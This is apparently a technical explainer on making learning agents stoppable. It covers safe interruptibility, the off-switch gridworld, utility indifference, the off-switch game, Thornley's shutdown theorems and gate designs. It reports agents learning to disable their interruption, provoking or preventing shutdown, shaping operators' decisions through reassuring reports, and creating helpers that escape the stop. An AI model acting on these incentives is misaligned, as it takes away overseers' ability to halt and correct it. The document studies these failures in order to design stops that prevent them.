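They propose to interrupt the agent by replacing its actions, which is what the gate formula describes. The robot's observations stay as they are, and from its side it looks as if it had chosen to halt. They then define safe interruptibility, which roughly means that interruptions during learning don't change what the agent finally learns to do. Let $\pi$ be the agent's own policy, and suppose that people have been interrupting it up to step $t$. From that point on, $V_t^{\pi}$ is the reward it would collect if nobody interrupted it again, and $V_t^{*}$ is the reward that the best possible policy would collect. The agent is safely interruptible if

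$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left( V_t^{*} - V_t^{\pi} \right) = 0$$

with probability 1. This must hold for every rule about when to interrupt and every substitute policy, given some schedule on which the cap $\theta_t$, the highest probability of obeying an interruption, rises to 1. A weaker version of the definition requires only that the average gap shrink to zero.

The definition doesn't cover whether the robot halts. An agent with a broken stop button could still satisfy it, so the definition can supplement the stop tests but not replace them.

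### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table of values $Q(s,a)$, each an estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha \cdot \text{target}$$

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

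$r$ is the reward for the step, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best available action next, while Sarsa uses the next action the agent actually takes.

Suppose a robot at a fork can take a short route worth 6 or a long route worth 10. Halfway along the long route is a doorway, where an operator makes the robot halt on half of its trips. A halted trip earns 0. With $\gamma = 1$, the two algorithms value the long route as follows:

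$$\text{Q-learning: } \max(10,\, 0) = 10 \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$$

Sarsa therefore switches to the short route, while Q-learning keeps taking the long one. If the operator never interrupted again, the Q-learning robot would earn 10 per trip, the most any policy could earn, and the Sarsa robot would earn 6. This difference persists.

The switch can happen quickly. If Sarsa starts with the correct value of 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, its estimate falls below 6 after 16 trips on average, or after only five if all of them are interrupted. Sarsa then rarely takes the long route again, so it has little chance to correct the estimate.

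Orseau and Armstrong also give a simple fix for Sarsa. When the operator interrupts the robot, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the imposed halt. In the example, the robot would almost always have gone through the doorway under its own policy, so the estimate stays close to 10.

Safe interruptibility can keep a robot on a route where people repeatedly have to halt it. While the interruptions continue, the Q-learning robot averages 5 per trip on such a route, although it could earn 6 on the other. If the doorway is dangerous, this also means relying on the stop more often. With ten trips a day, the operator halts the robot five times a day, and a stop that fails once in a thousand commands will fail about every 200 days. The Sarsa robot rarely needs halting. An operator who interrupts because a route is permanently unsafe should change the task or close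 the route, since a safely interruptible robot will not learn to avoid it.

### The conditions behind the proof

The proof for Q-learning assumes bounded rewards and a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The learning rate has to shrink at a suitable pace. The agent also has to try every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions, while its random exploration fades over time.

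This is why the cap has to start below 1: if the operator halted the robot at the doorway on every trip, it would never find out what lies beyond. One schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient is

$$\theta_t(s) = 1 - \frac{c'}{\sqrt{n_t(s)}}$$

where $n_t(s)$ counts the robot's visits to state $s$ and $c'$ is a constant that the designer chooses, above 0 and at most 1. With $c' = 1$, the cap reaches 0.99 only after 10,000 visits to the state, which sounds alarming for a safety device. But a designer who picks $c' = 0.01$ gets a cap of 0.99 on the first visit and 0.999 after 100. The robot then learns more slowly about whatever lies behind the interruptions, and for most stop signals that is an easy trade to accept.

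The bigger limitation is that the proof covers only versions of Q-learning and Sarsa that store a separate value for every state, while most robots and all language models use neural networks. Developers often train these networks with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and generally learn from the actions the agent takes. Leike and colleagues class these methods, like Sarsa, as not safely interruptible, though they can sometimes be repaired. Orseau and Armstrong say it's unclear whether every algorithm of this kind can be repaired easily.

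"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves the weaker version of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that learns to behave optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. Nobody could build that agent, but the proof suggests that greater intelligence doesn't by itself rule out safe interruptibility.

### The off-switch environment

Leike and colleagues tested the theory on two neural-network agents. In their off-switch environment, the agent walks through a small grid representing a warehouse. It loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching the goal. Each episode lasts at most 100 steps. A narrow corridor contains a tile that interrupts the agent with 50% probability and holds it there until the episode ends. A button disables the interruption, but reaching it takes a detour.

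An interrupted episode scores about −100, so an agent that walks straight down the corridor averages less than −25. An agent that first presses the button to disable the interruption loses a few points but is certain to reach the goal, so the visible reward strongly favours pressing it. The researchers wanted an agent that ignores the button, so their hidden performance measure counts only the episodes without an interruption, where the detour to the button wastes steps.

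A2C, a policy-gradient agent, and Rainbow, an agent based on Q-learning, each trained for a million steps. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow ignored it, as the theory predicts.

Rainbow's success depended on two details that a developer could easily get wrong. The first is that when the interruption overrode Rainbow's action, the program had to record the action carried out, not the one Rainbow had proposed. This took a change to the code. In the doorway example, if the log records "went through the door" on trips when the operator halted the robot, going through appears to earn 0 half the time. Its value falls to 5, and Q-learning switches routes just as Sarsa does. A gate should therefore report its substitute action to the learning algorithm.

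Rainbow normally also uses multi-step returns, though Leike and colleagues turned them off. Multi-step returns add up the actual rewards from several steps before updating an estimate. These rewards depend on what the agent did, interruptions included, so the method becomes partly like Sarsa. Knowing that an agent uses Q-learning is therefore not enough to conclude that it is safely interruptible.

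The evidence is modest. The environment is tiny, and the researchers discarded the worst-performing quarter of their 20 training runs for each agent because A2C was unstable. Rainbow's indifference to disturbances, which helps when they come from an operator, is also harmful when they are a real feature of the world, as another of their environments shows. An agent there can drink whisky for a small reward, after which it moves mostly at random and struggles to reach its goal. Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning values each state as if the agent could still follow its best policy afterwards. With a Sarsa update, the same agent learned to walk around the flask.

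The developer can check in two ways whether interruptions distort what the agent learns. They can read the code to find out which action the log records after an interruption and which action the update uses. They can also train several pairs of agents that differ only in whether anyone interrupts them during training, and then run all of them without interruptions. If the previously interrupted agents choose different routes from their partners more often than chance would explain, the interruptions have distorted what they learned. One pair is not enough because training varies so much between runs.

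The two checks matter only if the agent's weights change during use or the developer later trains on its logs. If a company trains new models on records of old sessions, leaving out every session that a user interrupted would repeat the mistake of deleting the rainy trips.

### When several agents learn together

An agent can also learn from interruptions to other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car learns that following too closely keeps the traffic moving, so Adam can no longer brake safely when he sees snow, even though his brakes still work.

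The paper gives each agent its own interruption operator, which is the single-agent gate with a separate button, substitute policy and cap $\theta$. The definition of safety had to change because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, and learning often never settles on an optimum.

El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore require that the probabilities of what an agent learns next not depend on $\theta$, given the agents' current value tables, the state and the action. The agents must also still explore everything. The paper calls these two requirements together dynamic safe interruptibility.

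Agents that observe everybody's actions can satisfy it with ordinary Q-learning. Interruptions change how often they see each combination of actions, but not what each combination pays. Agents that see only their own actions fail, even in a very simple game. Suppose robots A and B each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point if they match, and that interruptions force A to play 0 and B to play 1. If B currently prefers 1, it plays 0 only when it is exploring at random and nobody interrupts it. When A plays 0, it therefore earns the point with probability

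$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-\theta)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the probability that B explores. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, that is 10% without interruptions and 1% when $\theta$ is 0.9. Robot A can't tell that somebody interrupted B, so it simply learns that 0 is a worse choice than it really is.

The remedy is to tell every agent when any of them has been interrupted and to drop those steps from learning. Similar deletion went wrong for the warehouse robot, but it works here because, in the paper's model, the decision to interrupt depends on the situation before the step and never on how the step turns out. The person who fetches the warehouse robot reacts to the rain, which is part of the outcome of going outside, so deleting those trips hides the rain from the robot. Before discarding interrupted data, a developer should check what prompted the interruptions.

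Even with this remedy, interruptions can push the agents into some states more often than others and so influence which of several stable outcomes they reach. The proofs cover only agents that store their values in tables. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect that neural networks might overfit to the states where interruptions put the agents, and suggest training more often on data collected long after the last interruption.

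### Actions the stop doesn't cover

A stop signal that worked on an earlier version of an agent can fail to halt abilities the agent has gained since. If an engineer adds a gripper to the half-cheetah, the inhibitor is still connected to the six original joints, but someone has to connect it to the gripper's motor. Otherwise, the body halts while the gripper keeps squeezing. Similarly, a software agent that gains a job-scheduling tool can stop immediately, but a job it has already scheduled can still start later.

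The designer knows when a motor or tool is added and can keep an inventory of what halts each one and who last tested the halt. New uses of old actions are harder to notice. An arm that has always placed parts in a bin may learn to throw them, and a part in the air will keep moving after the arm has halted. An agent that can run commands may learn to start background programs, which may keep running after the agent is halted. A policy whose commands pass through a gate may learn to drive the machine too fast for the brakes to stop it in time.

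To find these cases, the tester has to watch the agent's surroundings as well as the agent. After each stop, a script can list the programs, scheduled jobs and network connections that remain and compare them with the list from the last approved version. For a robot, a camera can record whatever is still moving. Anything new in the list or the recording needs a way to stop it or a good reason to leave it running.

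Refusing whatever isn't on the inventory is safer than trying to foresee every addition. Tjoa and Guan built a rule like this into their grid robot, which has a detector for each kind of tile it knows and treats any tile that triggers none of them as something to avoid. On maps where a tenth of the tiles were lava, which it had never seen in training, the robot stepped on almost none of the lava. With the rule switched off, it did little to avoid lava. A harness could do the same by refusing to run any tool that has no tested stop. This catches new tools but not new uses of old ones, so the tester still has to watch what remains after a stop.

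### When to repeat the stop tests

Any change that could alter the path from the signal to the halt state requires retesting, though not always with the full set of tests.

| Change to the agent | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Any further training of a policy with a cooperative stop | All tests of stopping and of false stops |
| Further training of a policy behind an unchanged gate and halting controller | Stops from the fastest and least stable states the new policy reaches, and the check for actions that outlast the stop |
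| A new model version or new standing instructions for a language-model agent | All tests of written stop requests, and the check for actions that outlast the stop |
| A new motor, tool or permission | The inventory, and stops in the middle of each new action |
| A change to the gate, the harness or the signal's route | All tests, including whether the signal arrives |
| A new learning algorithm, or a change in what the logs record | The comparison of interrupted and uninterrupted training |
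| A heavier load, a new floor or worn brakes | Stopping latency and distance |

Weights that look unchanged are no reason to skip a test, as the edited language models and the grid robots showed.

An agent that learns continuously changes faster than anyone can test it. Supporting a claim that a physical robot's stop is 99.9% reliable takes about 50 hours of trials, so a robot that updates its weights every night would never run with a tested stop. Its owner can instead let a copy learn from the day's data while the robot keeps its tested weights. When the copy has improved enough to justify another 50 hours of trials, the owner tests its stop, installs the copy, and keeps the old version in case the new one fails.

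## When an agent has reason to prevent or provoke the stop

A stop usually changes how much reward an agent collects, so an agent that can influence whether the stop comes may have a reason to prevent or provoke it. In the off-switch environment, for example, A2C learned by trial and error to disable the interruption. An agent that plans ahead could work out the benefit of doing so without practising.

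Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing a job, and there is a 50% chance that its operator will stop it first. The agent can leave that chance alone, or give up 1 point to lower it to 10% or raise it to 90%. The table shows the agent's expected points, depending on how many points the designer gives it for being stopped.

| What the agent does | Chance of a stop | No payment | Payment of 10 | Payment of 20 |
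|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the stop alone | 50% | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Acts to prevent it | 10% | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Acts to provoke it | 90% | 0 | 9 | 18 |

Without a payment, the agent gains by preventing the stop, and with a payment of 20 it gains by provoking the stop. It leaves the stop alone only if the payment is between 7.5 and 12.5. If the agent loses 0.1 points for interfering instead of 1, that range shrinks to between 9.75 and 10.25. The right payment also changes as the agent works. If the agent discovers that the job is worth 100 points, a payment of 10 is far too low.

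A penalty for ignoring the signal doesn't help, because the agent in the table always obeys the signal but does better if the signal never comes.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises expected reward will give up some other reward to make the stop less likely if the reward for being stopped is too low, and to make it more likely if that reward is too high. They consider the second case potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't press its own stop button might do harm on purpose so that people press it.

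Some researchers have nevertheless explored agents that seek the stop. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a model from 2016 in which every state has a negative reward except shutdown, which has a reward of zero, so the best policy is to shut down immediately. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that giving an AI the goal of shutting down could serve as a tripwire, because an AI that escaped human control would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. It also argues that the incentive to manipulate people into pressing the button is less serious than Soares and colleagues suggest. That may be true of an AI that can reach its own off switch, but such an AI would shut down before doing any work. A working robot would have to be kept away from the switch, and it would then have an incentive to manipulate people into pressing it.

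### How common the motive would be

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) summarises a mathematical result by Turner and colleagues: under most reward functions, continuing is better for an agent than shutting down, because an agent that shuts down stays shut down and loses its other options. For example, if an agent can end up in any of ten lasting states, including shutdown, and each state's reward is random, shutdown has the highest reward only one time in ten.

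But training doesn't select reward functions at random. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes this objection to a related argument by Krakovna and Kramar, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. On that assumption, learning not to steal goats or garden snakes would not make an agent any less likely to steal an albino snake if it had never encountered one. Trained networks usually generalise better than that, so an agent that has learned to honour stop requests may well honour them in new situations.

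Thorstad's objection weakens the claim that almost any capable agent would resist a stop. It doesn't apply when the reward function clearly favours resisting, as in the table or the off-switch environment. In those cases, the designer can see the incentive by comparing the agent's reward with and without a stop.

### Making the agent indifferent to the stop

Soares and colleagues call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. For an agent with a shutdown button, they list five requirements:

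1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent the press.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
4. It creates helper agents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

Utility indifference is meant to meet these requirements by continuously adjusting the agent's compensatory utility. Armstrong proposed it in 2010 for an AI whose guard has a detonator. The AI would normally have a reason to seize the detonator, so he asked what would happen if the AI were indifferent to the explosion.

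In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, $U_N$ is the agent's score for its normal task and $U_S$ is its score for shutting down properly. After an action $a$, the agent's total score is

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if someone presses it} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press},\, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press},\, a]$$

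The correction $f(a)$ makes being stopped and continuing worth the same to the agent on average. If the agent expects 10 points from its job, a stop is also worth 10, and if it later expects 100, a stop is worth 100. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down when it observes the button press, and that it won't give up any of its normal score just to change how likely the press is.

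However, until the button is pressed, the agent behaves exactly as if it were certain that nobody will press it. This can give it a reason to provoke a stop. Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5 points. If it arranges for tails to trigger its own shutdown, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. The correction then makes the shutdown worth 10 as well. The agent therefore calculates a higher expected score if it has itself shut down whenever the coin lands tails, which breaks the third requirement.

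Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about counterfactuals might solve this. They are less hopeful about the fourth requirement, because an agent that behaves as if nobody will press the button has no reason to use resources to keep the shutdown working.

They also reject the more obvious remedy of penalising each kind of interference, because the agent would still gain by finding a kind that the designer's definition had missed. They compare the remedy to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil.

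### Treating the stop as information

An agent might also accept a stop because it takes the stop as evidence that its plan was bad. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

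Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always makes the right choice, waiting for her decision is worth 6 on average, because she blocks the plan whenever it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan might be either good or bad.

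This works only because the person's decision depends on whether the plan is good. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth 1, and the robot would do better to act immediately.

People also make mistakes. If the robot gives the plan probability $p$ of being good, and the person chooses wrongly with probability $e$, waiting is worth $10(p-e)$ and acting immediately is worth $10(2p-1)$.

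| Robot's confidence | Act immediately | Wait, person never errs | Wait, person errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

When the robot thinks its plan is probably good, it defers to a person only if it expects their error rate, $e$, to be no higher than its own chance of being wrong, $1-p$. A robot that is 99% confident in its plan would therefore bypass a person who errs 5% of the time.

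An agent is sometimes right to prevent a stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot's confidence can be misplaced. People most need to stop a robot when it is 99% sure of a bad plan, which is also when it has the least reason to let them.

More research has confirmed that the result is fragile. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person isn't fully rational, the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes a version by Garber and colleagues in which the robot and the person each see only part of the situation. In that version, giving the person more information can make the robot less willing to wait.

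Soares and colleagues had already objected, more fundamentally, that the robot's uncertainty doesn't cover mistakes in how the designers told it to resolve that uncertainty. Suppose they tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whatever that turns out to require. The robot may be unsure whether stimulants or opiates work better and may study people to find out. We would still expect it to resist anyone who tried to switch it off to prevent the drugging.

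### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks which agents would interfere with a shutdown button, without assuming that they maximise expected reward. He considers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to keep it from being pressed, or try to get it pressed. Saying that the agent "prefers" one outcome to another means only that it behaves as if it wanted that outcome more.

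His first theorem says that an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause the press. The theorem has six conditions, most of which are hard to give up in a useful agent. For example, the agent must think at least one step ahead, and its preference between two options mustn't depend on what else is available. It must also care only about the consequences of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

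This theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover from 0 to 5 of them in either a short run or a long run. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it regards 3 facts in a short run and 3 in a long run as equally good, it must prefer 4 facts in the short run to 3 in the long one. Each short run can therefore be exactly as good as at most one long run. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, the agent can lack a preference in at most 6, so it prefers one run to the other in at least 30.

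The agent might still leave the button alone if interfering meant giving up too much. Thornley's third theorem shows that this protection weakens as the agent becomes more patient. In his example, a moderately patient agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. It would therefore give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown and discover the 101. A designer could make the agent less patient by rewarding later results less, but that would also make it worse at long tasks.

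Thornley doubts that designers could rely on training an agent to dislike interfering, even though this possibility makes the condition about interference look like the easiest to break. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference it encountered in training, or its dislike might be too weak to outweigh an unusually large gain.

Thorstad replies that the theorems leave out the request to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting from the pavement but drops it when asked. A request gives an agent new information, since people are more likely to make one if continuing would be harmful. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also distinguish between interfering with a button nobody wants to press and interfering with it after someone has asked the agent to stop.

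This argument fairly describes a gap between the theorems and the disasters people fear from them. However, it assumes that the agent cares about what people want and interprets the request correctly, so it has the same weak points as the off-switch game. Thorstad is also mainly concerned with agents whose actions would lead to a catastrophe, where an urgent request would be strong evidence of harm. An operator who stops a warehouse robot to let a colleague past still needs it to stop, but that request is much weaker evidence that the robot's work is harmful.

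### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley's own proposal gives up a condition called completeness, which says that for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal. Under his proposal, the agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. The fact-finding agent would prefer 5 facts to 4 if both runs were short or both were long, but would have no preference between any short run and any long one.

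Under Thornley's proposal, the agent has no preference between a long run and a short one, but it doesn't regard them as equal. If it did, a small improvement to one would make it the better option, whereas adding another fact to the long run doesn't make the agent prefer it. If interfering with the button leaves the agent with one fact fewer however long the run lasts, the agent has no reason to interfere, because a longer run doesn't make up for the lost fact.

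According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Thornley, trained deep reinforcement-learning agents to behave this way. The agents collect coins in small grid worlds, where stepping on a button delays the end of the run. The training reward encourages them to vary the length of their runs, and the researchers measure the variation with a neutrality score:

$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_{l} P(l)\,\log_2 P(l)$$

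where $P(l)$ is the probability that the run has length $l$. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, while one that chooses the longer run 90% of the time scores 0.47. A second score, usefulness, compares the coins the agent collects with the most that it could have collected in a run of the same length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both scores in the grid worlds.

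Thorstad points out that an agent can score high on usefulness and still collect far fewer coins than it could have. Suppose an agent can collect at most 1 coin in a short run and 100 in a long one. If it chooses each length half the time and collects every coin it can, it has perfect usefulness but averages only 50.5 coins. An ordinary agent would always choose the long run and collect 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

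An operator may be more concerned that the neutral agent still delays the end of the run half the time. The theory guarantees only that the agent won't give anything up for the delay. An agent without a preference may delay a stop if it loses nothing by doing so, so the designer still has to make interference impossible or ensure that the agent loses something by it. The training also relies on a reward, so this is a trained stop with a different objective.

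### Whether a reward-free stop removes the motive

Tjoa and Guan's half-cheetah has no reason to interfere with its stop. Its controller doesn't predict what will happen later, and even if it did, no movement of its legs could change the inhibitor input. Soares and colleagues agree that simple agents are easy to shut down, and say that the difficulty begins when an agent can consider options such as preventing someone from pressing the shutdown button.

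A reactive controller trained with rewards is less certain to be safe. A2C learned to disable its interruption without planning, because training reinforced whatever actions had earned more reward. A designer can rule this out by ensuring that nothing the policy does, during training or afterwards, can affect the stop signal.

Planning alone isn't dangerous either, because an agent's goals matter only if it can influence the stop. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero almost certainly doesn't know that people can shut it down, and it couldn't prevent them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what those people want.

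A gate solves only part of the problem for the many software agents that can influence whether the stop signal comes, because the policy still controls everything the agent does before the signal. With a gate, the agent gets no reward for stopping, so it is in the "no payment" column of the first table. It gains 3 points by preventing the stop, just as it would if the designer had specified the stop through reward and set that reward to zero.

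Even when a stop earns no reward, an agent can have reason to prevent it or, sometimes, to provoke it. Designers often subtract a point for every step to make an agent work faster. If the agent expects to lose 20 more points before it finishes a job worth 5, stopping now leaves it 15 points better off, so it might gain by provoking the stop.

Safe interruptibility removes some of this motive because, as with utility indifference, the agent values its options as if it won't be stopped. It therefore has no reason to disable the stop, as Rainbow's behavior showed, but also no reason to keep it working.

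### What makes a gate sufficient

According to Thornley, a shutdown button is enough if it always works, people can always press it when they want to, and the agent always shuts down in response. A gate provides the last of these. The other two become four assumptions about the gate and its surroundings:

- Nothing the agent does can change the signal, the route it takes, the gate or the halting controller.
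- The person who sends the signal can see what the agent is doing without relying on the agent's own account, and the agent can't influence their decision in other ways.
- Everything that acts on the agent's behalf, including copies, helpers and scheduled jobs, is behind a gate that the same signal controls.
- The halting controller can bring the system safely to rest from every state that the agent can reach.

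If the first three assumptions hold, the agent might still be better off without a stop, but it can't change the chance of one. In the first table, that chance would be 50% whatever the agent did, so spending a point on interference would only lose the point. The fourth assumption makes the halt safe as well as certain.

A factory arm bolted to the floor nearly meets all four assumptions. Its controller can't reach the power switch, a person can see the arm move, it creates no helpers, and the brakes hold it in any position. An agent that can run commands on the server hosting its harness doesn't meet the first assumption, so its gate belongs on a separate machine, under an account the agent can't use.

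The assumption about the sender is harder to meet. If an operator decides whether to stop an agent mainly by reading its progress reports, the agent influences the decision with every report it writes. This needn't involve deception. Training that rewards agents for finishing their jobs also favours reports that reassure the operator, even if nobody intended that. The operator can instead watch the files the agent changes, the money it spends or a camera image, but for a complicated job it may be impossible to judge the work without the agent's explanation.

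The designer can also give the agent one short job at a time and let it earn nothing from later jobs, so that it has little to lose from a stop. This makes the agent less useful, which is the trade-off in Thornley's third theorem, but the loss may be acceptable if a separate program can divide a long project into short jobs. The agent would still have a reason to finish its current job, so this limit should supplement the gate rather than replace it.

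### Successors and helper agents

A stop that covers only the original agent can fail as soon as that agent creates another. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. The agent could design the machines to halt safely when someone presses its shutdown button, but an agent with utility indifference wouldn't do so if it took any extra effort. They prove that such an agent prefers whichever action is better for its normal task, however small the advantage and however badly the action interferes with shutdown.

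The correction term $f(a)$ causes this failure. If the agent builds machines that won't stop, $U_S$ falls because a shutdown would now go badly, but $f(a)$ rises by the same amount to keep the two cases equal. The agent therefore loses nothing by making its own stop ineffective.

Designers who require an agent to preserve the stop must also decide how much effort that is worth. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve it above all else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

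Nayebi's formal framework does include successors. It replaces the single reward with five separate scores. From most to least heavily weighted, they reward the agent for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to wait. Nayebi proves that in a one-step game, the best policy always waits for approval, keeps the switch working and sends only true messages.

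He then extends the result to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. He bounds the probability that such an agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, even if it has learned the five scores imperfectly.

The successors are safe because Nayebi defines the action of creating an agent so that the new agent inherits all five scores. The proof therefore assumes inheritance and doesn't show that an agent would choose it. Requiring inheritance is a sensible design rule, but someone still has to enforce it.

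The many-step theorem also has a condition that sharply limits its use. It involves the discount factor $\gamma$, which reduces the value of later rewards. One of the safety margins can be no larger than the fourth weight, $\alpha_4$, but the theorem requires every margin to exceed

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,B_{\max}$$

where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights plus a term for the task. Since $\alpha_4$ is the smallest of those four weights, $B_{\max}$ is more than $4\alpha_4$. The condition can therefore hold only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is less than 1, which means that $\gamma$ must be below 1/9. A reward two steps away would count for less than 1/81 of its value.

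This limit follows from the conditions Nayebi states, though he doesn't draw attention to it. An agent that impatient could hardly plan, so the guarantee excludes the patient agents, which are the most worrying according to Thornley's third theorem. The bound on failures also grows quickly with the number of steps. With $\gamma$ below 1/9, it multiplies the agent's errors by more than 7,000 over five steps and by more than 400 million over ten. Unless the errors are extremely small, the bound soon exceeds 100% and is no longer informative.

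Checking successors after the agent has created them has limits too. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate his safety conditions. His proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if some other program eventually finishes, which no general method can predict. He shows that a check over a limited number of steps is feasible, but an agent that passes it could still misbehave after those steps.

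A designer can restrict which agents are allowed to run instead of judging every possible agent. If the harness is the only program that can start a helper, it can put each one behind the same gate before the helper takes its first action. The stop then covers every helper, whatever its weights or instructions, and the original agent doesn't have to care about preserving the stop. Helpers inherit the stop because the harness enforces it, much as they inherit it by definition in Nayebi's work.

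The restriction works only where the harness has that control. An agent that can rent a server or send work to another company could start a helper that the harness doesn't control. The designer can withhold those permissions, or grant them only for services that accept the same stop signal and confirm when they have halted.
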